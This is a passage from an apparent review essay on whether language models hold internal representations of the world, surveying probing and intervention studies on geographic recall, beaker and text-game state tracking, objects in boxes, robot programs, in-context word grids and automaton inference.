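The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and much stronger models may represent places in finer detail. Most of the evidence from newer models comes from asking them for locations. In *Coordinates from Context* (2025), Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters were off by an average of 215 and 217 km when they gave a place's location from memory. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters was off by 326 km. In a separate test of reasoning about locations, the average errors were 36 to 92 km, so recall seems to have been the bigger problem.

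*The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 times for the coordinates of a monument in Innsbruck. The answers varied between attempts and were wrong in a consistent direction. *GPSBench* (2026) likewise reports that models can be reliable at coarse geographical reasoning but that users should not trust them for precise localization.

Such errors are weak evidence about whether a model has an internal map. A person who can sketch Europe quite accurately may not know Innsbruck's longitude, and a model could recite memorized coordinates without representing where places are relative to one another. Davis's question about distances would be more informative, as long as the researchers compared each answer with the positions decoded from the same model's activations.

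## Tracking situations in stories, programs and prompts

A language model can store a city's location during training because the location is the same in every text, but the contents of a beaker in a made-up experiment depend on what the text has described so far and may change with the next sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of such changing situations in BART and T5, two language models pretrained on ordinary text. Bowman cites the study as part of his evidence that models represent the outside world.

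### Beakers and text games

They used two kinds of text. In the first, each passage lists the amount and colour of the liquid in seven beakers, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. The second consists of transcripts of a text game in which a player explores rooms, opens containers and picks up objects.

Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned the models to continue these texts and then trained linear probes on the activations. The probes predicted a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that introduced it, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". BART and T5 process the whole passage before generating any text, so the activations at these early words can reflect instructions that come later.

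The table shows the percentage of beakers, or of objects and pairs of objects in the game, for which every fact was right.

| Method | Beakers | Text game |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on a network without pretraining | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
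| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Pretraining on ordinary text contributed much more than fine-tuning. T5 did nearly as well without fine-tuning, while a network trained only on the beaker texts did no better than assuming nothing had changed.

In the game, however, the probe was almost as accurate when it had to predict the facts about one object from T5's activations on the words for another, chosen at random. Its accuracy fell only from 94.6 to 93.2 per cent. The activations for one object may carry information about the whole scene, but the probe may also have learned which facts are usually true.

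Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use the information that the probes detected. They took two passages about the same seven beakers, each ending with an instruction to drain a different beaker completely. They then copied the activations for the beaker drained in the second passage into the first, creating a state in which both beakers should be empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the original passages. For BART, the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 per cent.

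### Answers that need no tracking

Kim and Schuster (2023) raised the objection from similar examples most directly in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, by counting how many answers a model could find without tracking anything. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, and in 62.7 per cent of cases a beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9 per cent, a beaker that had held liquid was now empty, which a model can infer from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker".

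Only 12.4 per cent of the cases really tested tracking. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of the easy cases and 3.1 per cent of the others. A rule that got every easy case right and every other case wrong would score 87.6 per cent, well above the best probe's 75.5 per cent.

Some of the easy cases are harder than they look, because the instructions sometimes identify a beaker by its contents. If the second and third beakers are red, a model has to connect the instruction with the description to work out that "pour the last red beaker into beaker 1" empties the third. The hard cases also require arithmetic and knowledge of how the colours mix, so a model could follow which liquids went where and still get the result wrong. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the setup or the models were at fault, but a probe that is right 3.1 per cent of the time is not good evidence of tracking.

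The text game had a similar problem. Some facts were the same in every game, such as which room a piece of furniture was in. Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer from the training data, without looking at the game, was right 88.5 per cent of the time. The T5 probe was right 96.9 per cent of the time, which closes about 73 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the text game result has held up better than the beaker result. But 73 per cent is probably an overestimate. The two scores may not cover the same set of facts, and a baseline that used the wording of the game would score higher, since "you close the chest" already reveals that the chest is closed. Wording is unlikely to explain all of the probe's success, because only about half of the player's actions share words with any of the facts that the probes had to find.

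A narrower flaw in the intervention was that the copied activations always came from a beaker that an instruction had just drained. The experiment therefore shows that the models recorded the draining and that this affected their later output, but not that they represent a beaker's contents in general. Kim and Schuster suggest repeating the experiment with instructions that don't reveal the final state.

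### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster then designed a test to block these shortcuts. It had to avoid situations that are common in ordinary text, since a model may have learned, for instance, that eggs often end up in bowls. No single word or phrase could reveal an answer, and any worked examples or training data had to share few words with the test. A model also should not succeed by filling new names into an example it had seen.

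In the test, seven boxes each hold up to three everyday objects, such as a book or a rock. Each of twelve random operations then puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one to another box. At the start and after every operation, the model has to complete "Box N contains" for each box. Kim and Schuster scored changed and unchanged boxes separately, and counted how many operations had affected each box.

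Each model's prompt included two worked examples. Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion parameters, and the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, mostly repeated each box's initial contents, so they failed on boxes whose contents had changed. GPT-3.5 still gave many correct answers after six or seven operations on the same box, although its accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. It did only slightly worse when the worked examples used different objects and wording from the test.

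Kim and Schuster found that all three versions of GPT-3.5 they tested did better than all three versions of GPT-3, and they attribute this to training on program code. One of the GPT-3.5 models had no additional training on human feedback, so feedback can't be the explanation. But OpenAI had not disclosed the size of these models or much about their training, so they may have differed in other ways too. A follow-up, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), also credits training on code.

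A much smaller T5 model learned the task after fine-tuning on box scenarios and was almost perfect on new scenarios of the same kind. A network without pretraining, given the same fine-tuning, nearly always answered that the box was empty. When the fine-tuning examples contained at most two operations, T5 was still right more than 45 per cent of the time on longer sequences. Pretraining on text had evidently helped T5 learn to track objects, though it still needed fine-tuning.

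The study won an award at ACL 2023, a major language-processing conference, according to Kim and Schuster's publication record. Later work casts doubt on its conclusion about size and code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* tested models on more natural stories and found that they did far better than earlier work had suggested, even with fewer than a billion parameters. People were far from perfect on the same stories. Numbered boxes are an odd subject for a text and may have made the models look worse than they are. But natural stories may bring back some of the ordinary word associations that the boxes were meant to exclude, so the scores are hard to compare.

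### Waiting for the question

A model can also pass the boxes test without keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including Kim and Schuster, examined how models find the answer. Most of their results come from CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama for programming.

They trained linear probes on the activations at the last word before the model names an object. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question asked about, and was right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

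Tang and colleagues conclude that the model waits until the question names a box and then gathers the relevant objects from the whole text at once. If the model had instead worked through the operations one by one after the question, with each layer updating the box's contents, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, but they did not.

Attention heads find an object that was put into a box by using its place in the order of the text. An instruction to remove an object instead gives it a tag that makes the model less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. This would probably cause errors if two boxes each held a book and someone removed only one of them. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error, found those errors in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

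This is arguably closer to searching a text than to following a situation. It also differs from Othello-GPT, which represents the whole board after every move. The difference may come from the task. An Othello move doesn't name the discs it flips, and any square may matter for the next move, so keeping the board current helps the network predict that move. In the boxes test, every operation names the objects it affects, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the models therefore gain little from updating anything before the question comes. Their probes were linear, so they could also have missed a record of the boxes stored in a nonlinear form.

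### Programs for a robot

Each command in a program changes the situation in a known way, so researchers can check a model's internal record of the situation exactly. For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on programs for a simulated robot. They first released the study in 2023 as "Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs". The 2024 conference title is narrower and closer to what they measured.

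The robot lives on an eight-by-eight grid and has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training texts shows five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The texts never show the grids in between. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

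Jin and Rinard trained probes to follow the robot while the network was writing. The probes had to give the direction the robot was facing, its position relative to where it started, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The score combines the three accuracies as a geometric mean:

score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

Over the second half of training, this score rose closely along with the share of correct programs. One would expect this if the network uses the robot's state to write programs, but both measures could also have improved for some other reason.

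As with the first Othello probes, the probe itself might be computing the answer, in this case by carrying out a list of commands stored in the activations. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed what the commands meant, then trained new probes to predict where the robot would have gone under the new meanings. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should be able to learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

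| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the false meanings, which is evidence that the network computes something about the robot's real state. But the drop was often small. The most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, so much of its original score may come from the probe's own ability to follow commands.

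Both sets of false meanings are imperfect comparisons. With left and right swapped, the robot's path is a mirror image of the real one unless an obstacle gets in the way. A probe could therefore convert the real state into the false one, and the small drop would understate how much the network represents. Reassigning all the commands makes conversion harder, but it also means that four of the five commands turn the robot instead of two, which may make its direction harder to track regardless of what the activations contain. The linear probe, which is the least able to compute the state itself, lost 5.9 and 10.1 points, though its score was modest to begin with.

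Jin and Rinard call this method an intervention, but it changes the labels for the probes and does not change the network's activations, so it can't show that the network uses the robot's state to choose the next command.

They also report that the network represents where the robot will be after commands it has not yet written. The evidence for this is thin. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3, compared with 75.6 for a baseline that predicts no change from the current state. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2 and the baseline scored 83.9. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the baseline is given the exact current state.

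### Layouts that exist only in the prompt

The robot's commands had the same meanings throughout training. In 2025, Park and colleagues asked what happens when a prompt gives familiar words a completely new arrangement. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave pretrained models a random walk, a list in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. After enough steps, words that were neighbours on the grid had similar activations. The usual measure is the Dirichlet energy,

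E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value, relative to the distances between all pairs of words, means that the activations reflect the grid.

The models could not have memorized these grids, because the words are arranged at random for each test. However, neighbours on the grid also appear next to each other in the prompt, and attention mixes in information from nearby words. This alone could make the neighbours' activations similar, so it is especially important to know whether the models can use the layout.

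Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models mostly could not use the representations they had formed from the prompt. They tested four openly available models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters. When the walk was at the start of the models' own reply, they reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When it was in the user's message, they struggled to do so, although their activations reflected the layout just as well.

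In a harder test, models were shown the walk and then pairs of words separated by a fixed step, such as two squares down, and had to name the partner of a new word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy reached only about 40 per cent. For pairs one square apart, this is little better than the 33 per cent expected from randomly picking a word seen next to the given one. That shortcut doesn't work for pairs two squares apart, so 40 per cent there suggests some use of the layout. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, which shows that they could learn the rule from the examples.

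Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert", meaning that researchers can read them but the model makes little use of them. They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out intermediate reasoning. These did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models they checked were nearly perfect when given the coordinates, so the difficulty was again in working out or using the layout. These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones.

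### Teaching a model to use its map

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported a simple remedy in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They showed the model up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk, pairs of words and answer. The words were names of fruits, arranged differently each time so that the model couldn't copy an answer from one example to the next.

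In the main experiment, accuracy rose with the number of examples and gradually levelled off for all three Qwen3 models on all five layouts. Examples helped even when their layout differed from the question's. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding solved examples, without much success, but they used at most three and kept the words in the same places.

The solved examples did not improve the models' map. Linear probes could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without the examples, and the Dirichlet energy barely changed. But the examples changed which directions in the activations encoded the map, so probes trained on prompts with solved examples failed on prompts without them.

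Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether the models were using the map more. They removed the differences between words along the probe's directions:

h′ = h − Π(h − h̄)

Here h is the activation for one word, h̄ is the average for all the words on the grid, and Π keeps only the part that lies along the probe's directions. They repeated this with newly trained probes, in case the model held the same information elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Removing the map did more damage, and the difference was larger when the prompt included solved examples.

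This is unusually direct evidence that having a representation is separate from using it. The model, the question and the readability of the map all stayed the same, but how much the model relied on the map depended on the rest of the prompt. A failure like the one Lepori and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that a model can never use its representation.

Matsutani and colleagues note that the solved examples can also help by teaching a model shortcuts, such as ruling out words that have already appeared as answers. They found that solved examples also improved performance on Othello, visual puzzles and web tasks, but their evidence that the models made more use of a map comes only from the word grids.

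### Discovering a hidden automaton

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (June 2026), Menaged, Lior and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can discover the rules of an unknown system by choosing what to ask, instead of being given observations from a random walk. The system is a deterministic finite automaton, like the one that represented Manhattan's streets. It accepts or rejects strings of symbols. For example, a very simple automaton with two states might accept only strings with an even number of a's.

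The agent can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct. It never sees the states, so it has to infer them from the answers, for instance by looking for continuations that distinguish two states, as in the distinction test for the taxi routes.

The models succeeded far less often as the automata grew. Reasoning models did much better than models that don't write out their reasoning, but they still chose poor queries, failed to combine the answers they received, and proposed automata that did not fit the evidence. Classic algorithms for the same problem were far more reliable and efficient.

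An experimenter can make a new automaton for every test, so memorized examples are unlikely to help much. The sharp drop in performance on larger automata is good evidence that these agents were poor at working out an unfamiliar system in full. But Menaged and colleagues judged the agents by their queries and proposals, and an agent that makes uninformative queries can fail even if it accurately represents everything it has learned.
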